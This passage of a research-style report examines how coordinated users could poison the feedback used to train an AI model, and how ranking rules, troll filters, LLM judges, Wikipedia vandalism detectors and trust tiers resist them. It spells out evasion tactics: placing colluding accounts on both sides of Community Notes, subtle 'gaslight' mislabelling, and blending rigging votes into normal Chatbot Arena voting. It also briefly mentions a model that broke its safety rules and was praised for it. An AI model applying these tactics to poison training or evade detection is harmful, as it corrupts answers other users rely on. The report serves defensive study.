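leaving out factors for how well the comparisons cover the possible answers. The second term becomes small only when $n$ is much larger than $k^2d$. For 140 participants $k^2$ is 19,600, whereas the users in the allergy example may have given a single rating each.

The guarantee also covers only one person lying alone, not a group. Even a perfect guarantee would not protect against the company, because the method is designed to satisfy participants on average and counts the company's accounts as participants. The company can report its wishes truthfully through those accounts, since it does want the assistant to recommend the supplement.

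### Agreement between people who usually disagree

The ranking rule of X's Community Notes does not rely on a simple majority. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, describes the core of it. For a rater $u$ and a note $n$, the software predicts a rating between 0 (not helpful) and 1 (helpful):

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_uf_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful and $i_u$ is how generous this rater is. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on one axis of opinion, which the software infers from past ratings. Their product is large when people like a note because it comes from their own side. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's helpfulness after adjusting for these factors. X publishes a note if $i_n$ is at least 0.40 and $f_n$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, subject to some further checks.

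Suppose the allergy claim were such a note. The 100 colluding raters stand at +1 on the axis and rate it 1, and the 40 honest raters stand at −1 and rate it 0. Leaving out individual generosity and the penalties that the software applies when fitting the numbers, the ratings require

$$\mu+i_n+f_n=1,\qquad \mu+i_n-f_n=0$$

so $f_n=0.5$ and $i_n=0.5-\mu$. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, put $\mu$ at 0.17 in X's data, which makes $i_n$ 0.33. X would not publish the note, although 71% of raters called it helpful. The sizes of the two groups do not appear in the equations, so recruiting more accounts on the same side would not help the company.

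The colluding group could succeed by placing accounts on both sides. If 50 of its accounts had first rated other notes the way the honest group did, the average rating would be 1 on one side and 50/90, or 0.56, on the other. The same calculation gives an $i_n$ of 0.61 and an $f_n$ of 0.22, and the note passes both tests. According to Laprevotte, the 2026 study *Gaming Consensus* found that real manipulation can take this form, with well-positioned accounts faking agreement across political camps.

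Attackers may find it easier to block notes than to publish them. Truong and colleagues ran X's open-source code on simulated ratings from 10,750 raters. When about 12% of the raters consistently marked helpful notes as unhelpful, the system stopped publishing any helpful notes. When coordinated raters targeted only one side's notes, they began to have an effect at about 5% of all raters and blocked every helpful note from that side at about 20%. Other notes appeared as usual. Polarisation among the honest raters lowered the number of attackers needed.

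X tries to exclude unreliable raters by dropping anyone whose ratings match the final decisions less than two-thirds of the time. In the simulations, this filter worked while bad raters were rare. Above about 12%, bad raters changed the final decisions to match their own ratings, so the filter stopped catching them.

These percentages are shares of all raters. X's data included 1.15 million raters, so 5% would be about 58,000 accounts, more than most groups could gather. Attacking individual notes takes far fewer accounts. In tests by Laprevotte, a single established account could block 24.4% of the notes it targeted under X's current rule, but five accounts working together could get only 4.0% of their targets published.

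For an assistant, this suggests that a bridging rule, which requires agreement across camps, would be better at keeping false lessons out than at letting honest corrections through. It would also be hard to apply. The X data that Truong and colleagues used contained about 71 ratings for each note and 115 from each rater, and the software uses these ratings to learn who usually disagrees with whom. But users of an assistant mostly rate answers that nobody else has seen. A developer would have to show the same answers to many people, and it is not obvious what the opposing camps would be on a question about supplements.

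### What these rules cost honest minorities

Now suppose there is no supplement company. A new version of the assistant starts recommending an ingredient that is dangerous for people with the allergy, and 40 of them complain in the same week. From the ratings alone, they look like a coordinated group, because they are few, they all say the same thing, most users disagree with them, and some have never rated anything before.

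Capping the number of ratings per account discards little honest feedback if each person has one complaint. But feedback on rare topics often comes from a few dedicated people. If five patients each found 20 different errors, a cap of one rating per account would discard 95 of their 100 corrections.

With a median, ratings from people with the allergy could have no effect. If 60 people without the allergy liked the recipe, the average rating would be +0.2, but the median would be +1, the same as if nobody had complained. The strategyproof method has a similar weakness. If more than half of the participants do not care whether an answer works with a screen reader, the median value of that feature is zero, however much it matters to blind users.

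Community Notes puts minorities at a disadvantage in several ways. Raters who are right but often outvoted can fall below the two-thirds threshold and lose their influence on later notes. Notes on obscure subjects also struggle to collect enough ratings. Laprevotte shows that, because of the penalties in the software, a note with $k$ ratings must have an average score, after the allowances for raters and their opinions, of at least

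$$0.40\left(1+\frac{8.97}{k}\right)$$

This is 0.76 for a note with 10 ratings and 0.44 for one with 100. Of about 530,000 unpublished notes that failed only the helpfulness test, a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Many would never get more, since 44% of the older notes in this group got no more ratings from eligible raters after the first day.

Laprevotte proposes publishing more of these notes by comparing each one with notes that X has already published. A note would qualify if its support and opposition on both sides were at least as favourable as those of five earlier notes, and if it would still qualify after one additional strongly negative rating. The rule also caps the weight of each rating. On 857,256 past notes, it would have added 35,945 to the 91,670 that X published. Randomly chosen raters found the additions about as helpful as the published notes that the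 new rule would have rejected.

The new rule made it harder to block a note, cutting a single account's success rate from 24.4% to 5.6%. But because the rule accepted less evidence, it also helped attackers who wanted to promote a note. Five colluding accounts could now get 17.7% of the notes they targeted published, more than four times as many as before.

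## Can bad feedback be recognised?

Caps and medians limit a hostile group's influence without identifying its members. If developers could recognise bad feedback, they could filter it out before training, and the number of attackers would matter much less. But a filter can miss bad feedback, which lowers its recall, or delete honest feedback, which lowers its precision.

### Helpers and trolls

Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta (2022) ran the most direct early test in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. They trained a classifier to tell safe chat messages from unsafe ones, using labels from a mixture of trolls and honest users, whom they called helpers. They simulated both groups with 30,000 messages that crowdworkers had written for an earlier project. Half used ordinary language, and the crowdworkers had worded the other half to be hard to classify, for example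 by being offensive without a swear word.

Each simulated user supplied about ten labelled messages. A training set had only 200 messages, so it represented about 20 users, and in the main tests half of them were trolls. Standard trolls mislabelled 80% of their messages. Master trolls also mislabelled 80%, but their messages, both safe and unsafe, were all hard to classify. Lazy trolls labelled 80% of theirs at random, so they were often right by luck. Safe trolls called everything safe, and unsafe trolls called everything unsafe. Gaslight trolls sent only subtle unsafe messages and called them all safe.

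Most of the filters first predicted each training message's label using a classifier that had not trained on that message. To do this, the researchers split the messages into several parts and predicted the labels in each part with a classifier trained on the others. Per-example removal deleted each message whose label differed from the prediction. Per-user removal deleted all messages from users whose labels differed too often. A combined filter deleted all messages from the worst users, then the suspicious messages from everyone else.

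A softer version gave each message a score that took the user's other messages into account:

$$\text{score}(x)=\alpha f(x)+(1-\alpha)\,\bar f_{\text{others}},\qquad f(x)=y\,p+(1-y)(1-p)$$

Here $y$ is the user's label, 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, and $p$ is the classifier's probability that the message is unsafe. So $f$ measures how much the classifier agrees with the label, and $\bar f_{\text{others}}$ is the average of $f$ over the same user's other messages. Suppose a user labels a message safe but the classifier gives it a 90% probability of being unsafe, so $f=0.1$. With $\alpha=0.5$, the message scores 0.5 if $\bar f_{\text{others}}$ is 0.9, but only 0.2 if it is 0.3. A threshold of 0.4 would keep the message in the first case and delete it in the second.

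The table gives the final classifier's error on a clean test set. This is the average of its error rates on safe and unsafe messages, so guessing would give 50%. The last column is for a filter given the exact set of false labels.

| Trolls (half of users) | No filter | Per-example | Per-user | Combined | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
| Master | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 5% |
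| Lazy | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Gaslight | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

With no trolls, the error was 4%. Standard trolls raised it to 31%, and the combined filter reduced it to 12%. The filter found 83% of the false labels, but 46% of the messages it deleted had correct labels. The classifier still improved because keeping the false labels did more harm than losing some correctly labelled messages. On data from helpers alone, the combined filter raised the error by only one percentage point.

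Against standard trolls, deleting all of a user's messages worked less well than deleting single messages, because these trolls also gave some correct labels. Combining evidence about the user with evidence about each message worked best.

### Why the subtle trolls got through

Against gaslight trolls, however, none of the six filters that Ju and colleagues tried reduced the classifier's error rate. Five raised it from 21% to between 28% and 38%. The sixth, which blends each user's label with the classifier's own prediction during training, left it at 21%.

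These filters work only if the classifier's predictions differ from the false labels, but a weak classifier tends to classify subtle unsafe messages as safe. The classifier has also just been trained on other gaslight messages labelled "safe". Its predictions therefore tend to match the trolls' false labels, and per-example removal found only 12% of them. Of the messages it deleted, 71% had correct labels. Many of these were probably honest reports of unsafe text, which were removed because the classifier had learned to label most messages safe.

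Ju and colleagues point to another likely cause. The helpers sent only ordinary messages, so nobody in the experiment labelled the subtle ones correctly. Dilution fails on rare topics for the same reason, and here the filter also had no correct labels to compare the false ones against. The paper does not explain why per-user removal led to the highest error of all, even though it deleted only falsely labelled messages and found 63% of them.

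The researchers then checked their filters on conversations from BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot. Crowdworkers judged 31% of the users' messages to be poor quality, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. For the test, three crowdworkers labelled each of 527 messages from 81 conversations. These users had not labelled anything, so the researchers replaced the agreement score with the output of an existing safety classifier. Averaging over a user's messages again gave better precision and recall than judging each message alone.

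That is useful evidence from real users, but the check covered what people typed to a chatbot, which is easier to judge than whether their opinion of its answers is sincere. It also measured only how well the filters found poor messages, without training a chatbot on the rest.

### Can a language model judge the feedback?

The classifier in Meta's experiment had 128 million parameters. A current language model contains far more knowledge and might detect subtle abuse that the small classifier missed. But it can filter feedback only if it can determine what the user meant and whether the user was right.

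The first task is manageable. The filter that Kongsilp built for nightly learning reads the user's request and reaction, but never the assistant's answer. The filter is not updated while the assistant trains, so the assistant's training cannot change how the filter scores it. The second of the filter's three versions gave a verdict only when its confidence passed a threshold, which Kongsilp set so that the filter would mistake at most 3% of negative reactions for approval. On reactions set aside for testing, it gave a verdict on 30% and mistook 2.9% of the negative ones for approval. On kinds of task left out of its training, that error rate ranged from 0.5% to 8.1%. A larger model had labelled the reactions, so these error rates measure how often the filter disagreed with that model.

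Abstaining is a sensible response to ambiguity, and a later version of the filter also handled polite thanks for failed work. But the filter does not protect against lies, because it would classify an attacker's "perfect, exactly right" as approval, which is what the attacker wants.

To catch the lie, the filter has to judge the answer. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested how well a strong language model does this when the user has information the model might lack. They had a model revise each faulty answer twice, once with a user's comment and once without it. Some faults were artificial, such as a missing condition that made a database command delete every account, and others came from real conversations.

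With the comment, the larger of two revising models fixed 89% of the problems in the real conversations, compared with 70% without it. The smaller model fixed 53% with the comment and 26% without it. The researchers then selected the cases in which only the revision that used the comment had fixed the problem, and asked a judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which revision was better. On the real conversations, the judge chose the corrected revision in just 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. On the artificial faults, it chose the corrected revision in 55% of cases for the larger model and 81% for the smaller one.

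Ties counted as failures, so a 34% success rate does not necessarily mean that the judge did worse than guessing. The results on real conversations also depend on another model's judgement of which answers were fixed, which agreed only weakly with a human annotator's. Agreement was strong on the artificial faults, where the larger model showed the same weakness. In a further test, a model acting as judge was right 88% of the time on faults it could have repaired itself and 72% of the time on faults it could repair only with help.

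The most valuable user corrections supply information the model lacks, but a judge is worst at confirming these. A filter that accepts only corrections matching the judge's own answers discards much of what users can teach, while one that also accepts corrections the judge can't confirm has no good way to exclude a well-written falsehood.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used a filter that asks a model whether each comment should apply to everyone who asks the same question. It would exclude a complaint that a recipe isn't vegan if the user had only asked for a pasta recipe. The model kept 48% of the comments, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its decisions. Such a filter would stop many personal tastes from spreading to a shared model, but an attacker can get past it by stating a falsehood as a general fact.

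In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Meta did very little filtering when it trained on "Love" reactions from users of its Meta AI chatbot. It kept adversarial examples in the data, partly to avoid introducing unexpected biases. It also used two other reward models, one based on experts' preferences and a safety model that penalises harmful answers. The safety model should help in cases like the one in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), where a user praised a model for answers that broke its safety rules. But it is not designed to penalise answers for recommending one harmless product too often.

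Other filters look for unusual patterns in preference data without checking whether an answer is true. *SAFER* (2025) notes that several of them rely on aggregate statistics and may overlook subtle but valuable judgments. It proposes using the reward model's internal features instead to find preference pairs that have an unusual effect on safety. An attacker can also design poisoned data to look normal. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), which attacks image generators, tested statistical detectors that flag pairs with unusual scores. In one result, the share of poisoned pairs the detector caught was smaller than the share of clean pairs it was set to flag by mistake, which is worse than picking pairs at random.

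Some researchers therefore try to do without detection. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes versions of DPO that tolerate a limited number of falsified comparisons, as the method of Yang and colleagues does.

### Two decades of catching vandals

Wikipedia's detectors have had much longer to improve, and they work on real attacks. ClueBot NG uses a neural network trained on past edits. Its operators set the share of good edits it may wrongly revert, which determines the share of vandalism it catches. In *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), a discussion among Wikipedia's editors, one of the developers put the false-positive rate at 0.25% and said that editors generally accepted this in exchange for removing over half of vandalism. The developer also said that most of the wrongly reverted edits were poor ones that resembled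 vandalism.

English Wikipedia receives about 142,000 edits a day, according to *ORES* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2020). Even at a rate of 0.25%, a bot that checked them all at this setting could wrongly revert about 350 a day.

ORES gives each edit two scores, one for whether it is damaging and one for whether the editor meant well. Editors who use it choose their own thresholds. Its inputs include swear words, informal language, and facts about the edit, the page and the user. ERCIM's *New filters for edit review/Quality and Intent Filters*, a help page for patrollers, says that a broad filter based on these scores catches about 82% of problem edits on English Wikipedia, and that about 15% of the edits it flags are problems. It also says that fewer than 5 in 100 edits are bad. If exactly 5 in 100 were bad, the filter would flag about 27 of every 100 edits to find four of the five bad ones. This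 helps someone who is going to check the flagged edits anyway, but it would be a very bad rule for automatic deletion because most of the flagged edits are fine.

A different approach ignores the text and uses the editor's behaviour. *VEWS* (Kumar, Spezzano and Subrahmanian, 2015) compares 17,027 registered users whom Wikipedia had blocked for vandalism with 16,549 harmless users. Its system uses the order and speed of a user's edits, whether consecutive pages are linked, and whether the user edits discussion pages. About 65% of the harmless users made their first edit on a discussion page or another page outside the articles, compared with 10% of the vandals. Where a user made their first edit was enough on its own to classify 77.4% of users correctly.

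With all its features, VEWS was 87.8% accurate, compared with 71.4% for treating everyone ClueBot NG had reverted at least once as a vandal. VEWS found about 2,600 more vandals, and when both systems found the same person, VEWS did so 2.4 edits earlier on average. Most of its accuracy came from a user's first ten edits. Combining the two systems raised accuracy to 88.6%, so text and behaviour each partly compensated for what the other missed.

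These figures would be worse in use, because half of the users in the test set were vandals. VEWS wrongly classed 13% of the harmless users as vandals. If only one account in a hundred belonged to a vandal, about 7% of the accounts it flagged would be vandals' accounts. A vandal who knew how VEWS worked could also try to avoid being flagged by starting with a polite remark on a discussion page.

The Wikimedia Foundation's revert-risk models use both text and user data. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes one trained on edits in 47 languages to predict whether somebody would revert an edit. A language model first scores the text that the edit adds, removes or changes, and a second classifier combines these scores with data about the edit and its author. The researchers tested versions with and without each kind of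 information, on the languages that ORES also covers.

| Information used | Chance of ranking a bad edit above a good one | Precision at 75% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Only whether the editor is anonymous | 0.75 | 7% |
| Basic edit data | 0.82 | 18% |
| Basic edit data and text | 0.84 | 20% |
| Basic edit data and user data | 0.87 | 27% |
| All of these | 0.88 | 28% |
| ORES | 0.84 | 22% |

Information about who made an edit helped detection considerably more than the edit's text did, but it also biases a detector against newcomers, who have no track record. When set to catch 75% of the reverted edits, even the best version of the detector was wrong about nearly three-quarters of the edits it flagged.

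A newer model for Wikidata, the database of facts behind many Wikipedia pages and voice assistants, makes more use of an edit's content. In 2017 a vandal changed Bulgaria's national anthem there to the pop song "Despacito", and iPhones repeated it to people who asked. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that turns such changes into words, so that one language model can assess them along with ordinary text. The system ranked a reverted edit above an unreverted one with probability 0.924. Patrollers would have to review 29% of all edits to find 99% of the reverted ones, compared with 55% using ORES.

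### When software acts on the score

The Wikimedia Foundation built Automoderator, which automatically reverts edits whose revert-risk score passes a threshold. *Automoderator as an Example of Community-Driven Development* (Lo and Walton, 2024) explains that each language community decides whether to use it and can change its settings. Editors can follow its estimated false-positive rate on a public dashboard. Five Wikipedias were using it at the time.

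Choosing the threshold has proved difficult. For the multilingual model, the Foundation estimated that a score of 0.87 corresponds to about 1% wrong reverts and a score of 0.65 to about 10%. *Quantitative analysis comparing anti-vandalism bots and Automoderator*, a discussion on the developers' task tracker, Wikimedia Phabricator, reports that staff applied the stricter threshold to 4,508 edits from one week in January 2026 on the Simple English Wikipedia. Automoderator would have reverted more than 500 of them. People and bots together had actually reverted 509, and staff did not believe that the software could find nearly every bad edit while making so few mistakes. They concluded that the threshold, estimated on the Indonesian Wikipedia, was probably wrong for the Simple English one.

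Romanian Wikipedia had a measured error rate of 1.7% at a threshold of 0.95. But this counts only the reverts that someone other than the original author later undid. A newcomer whose good edit is reverted may leave, and the mistake is then not counted.

Romanian patrollers had earlier examined edits that scored at least 0.93 on the revert-risk models and would have reverted only about 53% of them, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Enable communities to configure automated reversion of bad edits*. The volunteer who ran the test realised that another bot had already removed some edits from the sample, probably the clearest vandalism. On better samples the precision still reached only about 70%, while the project was aiming for 90% accuracy. The models also found different problems. ORES caught habits that annoyed local editors, one revert-risk model caught damaged page layouts, and the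 multilingual one caught borderline changes to facts.

Developers should expect similar trouble when moving a filter from one group of users to another. Programmers and people asking for medical advice complain about different things, so a threshold tuned on one group may discard far too much feedback from the other.

### Falsehoods that nobody reverted

All these figures leave out some of the most harmful edits. A detector trained on reverts learns what editors noticed and objected to. If someone adds a plausible false date and nobody notices, it counts as a good edit in the data. A test based on reverts then lowers a detector's score for flagging the edit, but not for missing it. The 99% in the Wikidata study is therefore a share of the vandalism that people caught.

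Reverts also happen for reasons other than vandalism. The Wikidata researchers discarded about 58% of the edits marked as reverted, because editors had undone their own work or kept reverting each other. They then asked an experienced editor to judge 1,000 edits independently. The new model did equally well on this sample, which is reassuring, but the researchers left out 245 edits that the editor was unsure about. A careful falsehood would most likely be among these.

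The false claim about John Seigenthaler, which stayed in Wikipedia for months, would have been hard for most of these detectors to catch. It was a calm sentence linking a public figure to a historical event, with no swear words or odd formatting. A detector might flag it because the author is new, but it would treat a true sentence from the same author much the same way. None of these detectors checks whether a source supports the claim.

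Hoaxes that begin as new articles bypass some detectors. The multilingual revert-risk model was not trained on edits that create pages, and Automoderator's program, published in Wikimedia's *Code Coverage*, skips such edits.

### When bad feedback is rare

Suppose a developer receives 1,000,000 pieces of feedback and 1% of them are malicious. Its detector catches 90% of the malicious feedback and wrongly flags 1% of the honest feedback, which would be excellent by the standards of the wiki models.

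| | Malicious | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 9,900 | 18,900 |
| Let through | 1,000 | 980,100 | 981,100 |

Only 48% of the flagged feedback is malicious. If $\pi$ is the malicious share, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, the precision is

$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

and it falls quickly as attacks become rarer. If 0.1% of the feedback were malicious, the same detector would be right about 8% of the time. To reach a precision of 90% in the original example, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% without losing any recall.

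People use "false-positive rate" for two different quantities, which can hide this problem. In the table, it is the share of honest feedback that the detector flags. The 1% estimate for Automoderator is the share of its reverts that are wrong. The equivalent figure in this example, the share of flags that are wrong, would be 52%.

How much the false alarms matter depends on what the developer does next. Staff would need 315 hours to read every flagged conversation at a minute each. If software deletes everything flagged, the developer loses 1% of the honest feedback, which a large service could easily do without if the losses were spread evenly. The losses might be uneven, because many detectors would classify the few honest complaints about a rare allergy as unusual.

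The 1,000 malicious items that get through are five times the 200 that Hillel and colleagues used to change a small model's answers. Whether they do any damage depends on which items the detector misses. If it missed one in ten at random, only about 20 of a campaign's 200 ratings would get through, which might be too few to change the model's answers. But attackers can rephrase their feedback until it looks ordinary. Overall recall could then stay at 90% because the detector catches thousands of easily detected trolls, even if it misses nearly all the ratings from one careful campaign.

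### Judging accounts as well as items

The wiki results and Meta's experiment both show that a contributor's record reveals things that a single contribution does not. For example, suppose a weak filter flags 10% of an honest user's ratings and 30% of an attacker's, independently each time. One flag is only slight evidence that a user is an attacker. But if the developer ignores every account with at least three flags in ten ratings, it excludes 62% of the attackers and 7% of the honest users. With 50 ratings per account and a threshold of ten flags, it excludes 96% of the attackers and about 2% of the honest users.

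The calculation needs accounts with a history, so it fails against someone who gives one rating from each of a hundred accounts. It also assumes that an honest user's flags are unrelated to each other. A specialist who keeps correcting the same widespread error would be flagged repeatedly for accurate feedback, and a longer record would only raise the filter's estimate of the probability that this person was an attacker.

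Researchers have tested account-level detection on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by letting visitors vote between two anonymous answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) proposes comparing each voter with the way honest voters usually behave. For a series of votes $x_1,\dots,x_n$, it calculates

$$T=-2\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln \Pr(x_i\mid\text{honest})$$

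which grows as the votes become less typical. The site would flag a voter whose $T$ was higher than about 99% of simulated honest voters would reach. This caught attackers who promoted one model and voted at random the rest of the time. Attackers who followed the public ranking in their other votes easily avoided it. The site could set a trap by publishing slightly altered rankings and looking for voters who copied the alterations, but the more it altered the rankings, the less useful they would be to everyone else.

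*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found a similar limit. A rule that suspended accounts for casting the same vote many times in a row removed 80% of what the simplest attack gained. A test of voting patterns worked against a more sophisticated attack until the attacker cast about a fifth of their votes normally. Detection then fell to 20%, and the attacker lost less than 15% of the gain. Blending in would be even easier on an AI assistant, because an attacker who also uses it for real work produces honest ratings anyway. An attacker could also hijack accounts, as the email spammers did.

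Developers of feedback filters also lack the labels that made the wiki detectors possible. Wikipedia's editors revert bad edits as part of their normal work, which provided hundreds of thousands of examples for training the multilingual model. Nobody reverts bad ratings in this way, so Ju and colleagues had to invent their trolls, and Kongsilp used labels from another model. A developer could train a detector on fake attacks planted in its own data, but the detector would mainly learn to recognise attacks that the developer's staff had thought of.

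The developer could instead pay people to label a random sample of real feedback. If 1% were malicious, they would have to examine 10,000 conversations to find about 100 examples, and they would recognise some kinds much more easily than others. Praise for gibberish, abuse or false statements that reviewers can look up is easy to recognise. But when a user gives a thumbs-up to an answer that recommends one decent brand of headphones over another, the answer may be accurate, and reviewers can't tell a paid promoter from a satisfied customer because both would leave the same record.

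## Do trust tiers stop attackers at a bearable cost?

If a developer caps each account's influence, a company that wants to change a shared model's behavior needs many accounts. Trust tiers, which grant accounts more rights or influence based on age, activity or vetting, make each of those accounts more expensive. A developer can check an account's age and history even when it can't tell whether a rating is sincere.

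### How accounts earn influence

Wikipedia's tiers matter mainly on protected pages. After four days and ten edits, an account becomes autoconfirmed and can edit semi-protected pages and create articles. After 30 days and 500 edits, it becomes extended confirmed and can also edit pages on some of the most disputed subjects, such as the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. According to *Extended confirmed definition* (2025), a Wikipedia request for comment, about 18,100 articles required the lower threshold in May 2025 and about 7,800 required the higher one. Administrators can also appoint experienced editors as reviewers, who approve newcomers' changes to certain pages before most readers see them.

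Both waiting periods used to start at registration. A vandal could open an account, leave it unused for four days and then become autoconfirmed within minutes by making ten quick edits. In May 2026 Wikipedia's developers closed this gap by counting the four days from the first edit (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Reconfigure autoconfirmed group so that account age is counted from first edit*). In August, editors of the English edition agreed to count from the first edit at both levels (Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49, 2026, *Again and Again*). They left the thresholds unchanged, and the editor who closed the discussion noted a general lack of evidence for changing them.

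Slashdot, a technology news site, developed a different system for its comment section. Users earned karma when others raised the ratings of their comments. The software then picked moderators at random from users with high karma and let them rate comments for a short time. Other users saw a random selection of the moderators' decisions and marked each as fair or unfair. Chen, Xu and Whinston explain that these reviews could change a moderator's karma, and therefore their chance of moderating again.

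Thousands of people moderated under this system, and Lampe and Resnick's *Slash(dot) and Burn* found that users generally agreed the ratings were fair. But much of a conversation could pass before moderators identified its best and worst comments. A model that retrains every five hours might learn from a bad rating before anyone reviews the person who gave it.

### Turning a record into a weight

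For an assistant, a tier could set how strongly each piece of feedback affects training. One simple rule would multiply the loss on each item by

$$w=\min\Big(1,\frac{d}{30}\Big)\cdot\frac{g+1}{g+b+2}$$

where $d$ is the number of days since the account first gave feedback, $g$ is the number of its past ratings that spot checks confirmed, and $b$ is the number they contradicted. A new account has a weight of 0. After 15 days and eight confirmed ratings it has 0.45, and after 30 days and 48 confirmed ratings it has 0.98. KTO's loss weights could carry such a number.

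The age term is easy to calculate, but the record requires checking users' ratings. Confirming 48 ratings for each of 100,000 users would take 4.8 million checks. If staff checked only one rating in 20, a user would have to give about 960 ratings to have 48 checked. Most developers would therefore use easier measures, such as whether a user has paid for the service or usually agrees with other users. An attacker can meet those more easily than build a record of accurate ratings.

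The rule also reduces an account's weight too little after false ratings. Suppose an account with 48 confirmed ratings gives ten false ones. Even if staff catch all ten, its weight falls only to 0.82. If they check one rating in 20, they have a 60% chance of catching none. A harsher rule could cut an account's weight to zero after one contradicted rating, but it would also penalize honest users who make mistakes. A user who is right 95% of the time has a 64% chance of failing at least one of 20 checks.

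### What a barrier costs honest contributors

The least demanding tier requires only a free account, and even that has a measurable downside. *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* (Hill and Shaw, 2020) studied 136 wikis that had let anyone edit and then suddenly required people to log in. All were hosted by Wikia, a company whose wikis covered subjects such as video games, television shows and food. Hill and Shaw estimated how much activity changed at the moment the requirement took effect, after allowing for each wiki's own trend in the surrounding weeks.

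| Weekly activity on a typical wiki | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that someone later reverted | 44 | 10 | −77% |
| Edits that nobody reverted | 617 | 409 | −34% |
| Lasting words (each word counts once for every later version it survives) | 126,000 | 70,200 | −44% |
| Accounts making their first edit | 6.6 | 8.1 | +22% |

The barrier cut reverted edits from 6.7% of the total to 2.4%, but the typical wiki lost about six acceptable edits for every bad one it avoided. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a bad edit does. Six good edits seems a lot to lose when a wiki can undo a bad one in seconds, but a developer who can't remove a bad lesson from a model's weights might accept that loss.

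People who already had accounts also contributed less, although they only had to log in. Their unreverted edits fell by about 37%. Hill and Shaw attribute this to the loss of outsiders' contributions, since a stranger's clumsy addition often prompts a regular to improve the page. Some of the lost edits must have been repairs that were no longer needed, but undoing 34 bad edits would account for at most 34 of the 208 lost.

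Individual wikis varied widely around the average. The number of new editors fell on 73 wikis and rose on 60, and unreverted edits rose on 50. The administrators had requested or at least agreed to the change, so these communities may have had worse trouble with vandals than most.

An assistant would probably lose fewer contributors this way. Its users come to get their own work done, and many already have accounts. A user who writes "that's wrong, the meeting is on Tuesday" wants a better answer and would say so whether or not it affected training. If the developer quietly gives feedback from new accounts a low weight, these users have no reason to leave.

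Quiet weighting also has a drawback. *Don't Bite the Newbies* (Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl, 2011) compared 200,000 Wikipedia edits that other editors had reverted with 200,000 that they had left alone. Each edit came from a different registered editor, and the reverted sample excluded vandalism. A revert roughly halved the odds that the editor would still be active eight weeks later. The effect was worst for newcomers, and a revert by a veteran drove away more of them than a revert by another newcomer.

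Reverted editors who stayed did better work. Their chance of being reverted again fell from 11% to about 7%, partly because they were more cautious and changed fewer words at a time. But their output of lasting words rose more than that of unreverted editors, and the average gain remained positive even when Halfaker and colleagues counted the people who had left. They conclude that reverts teach people how to contribute.

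A user whose ratings are silently ignored doesn't learn how to give better feedback. The developer could explain why it rejected a correction, which might help an honest specialist add a source next time, but would also help an attacker find out which false corrections get through.

### When to close the door

A developer need not apply the same tier to every topic. Ruprechter, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Protection from Evil and Good*, tested what happens when Wikipedia's administrators restrict editing on a single page. They collected ten years of protection requests and matched pages that administrators had agreed to protect with similar pages they had declined to protect. This is a better comparison than one between protected and ordinary pages, because in both groups an editor had seen enough trouble to request protection. The matched set contained 48,308 requests, half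 of them granted.

Protection helped articles that were already good and harmed poor ones. Without it, the good articles got worse and the poor ones improved. The effect was stronger for geography, history and society than for culture, and science and technology articles showed no notable effect. Quality was scored automatically from an article's structure and text, so the study can't show whether protected articles became more accurate.

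For an assistant, this suggests high thresholds on topics it already handles well, since newcomers can add little there and an attack could make good answers worse. On topics where its answers are poor, a strict tier would preserve the errors by ignoring accurate complaints from first-time raters. Ruprechter and colleagues also found that most protections on Wikipedia were temporary and often lasted a week or less. A developer could similarly raise the threshold on a topic during a suspected campaign and lower it afterwards.

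*Essential work* (XiaoXiao-WMF, 2024), a task log kept by Wikimedia staff, covers more than a thousand articles related to the 2024 US elections. As administrators protected more of these articles, the share of edits from unregistered people fell. Editors reverted 9.5% of the 142,538 edits made from January to October, and half of those reverts came within about an hour and a half. Only 753 edits had a very high revert-risk score. Editors reverted 77% of these, half of them in under two minutes.

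Those obvious cases made up only about 4% of what editors reverted. Formisano, Hine and colleagues (2026), in *Editorial governance under pressure*, studied US politicians' pages during the same election and classified more than 1,700 edits by hand. They also found that editors responded quickly to high-risk edits, while less conspicuous problems could stay up for long periods. About 1% of the edits contained overt misinformation, mostly biased wording rather than false facts. A tier that keeps out people who type insults would do little to stop a patient editor from slanting the wording, for example by calling one candidate "controversial" and the other "outspoken".

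### Trusted accounts get less scrutiny

Moderators who rely on an account's status may stop looking closely at what the account does. In *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021) measured this on 23 language editions of Wikipedia. The software there puts a coloured flag on an edit when its ORES damage score passes a threshold. Edits just above and just below the threshold carry nearly the same risk, so a sudden jump in reverts there shows the flag's effect.

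| Flag and type of editor | Reverted just below the threshold | Reverted just above it |
|---|---|---|
| "Maybe damaging", unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| "Maybe damaging", registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| "Likely damaging", unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% |
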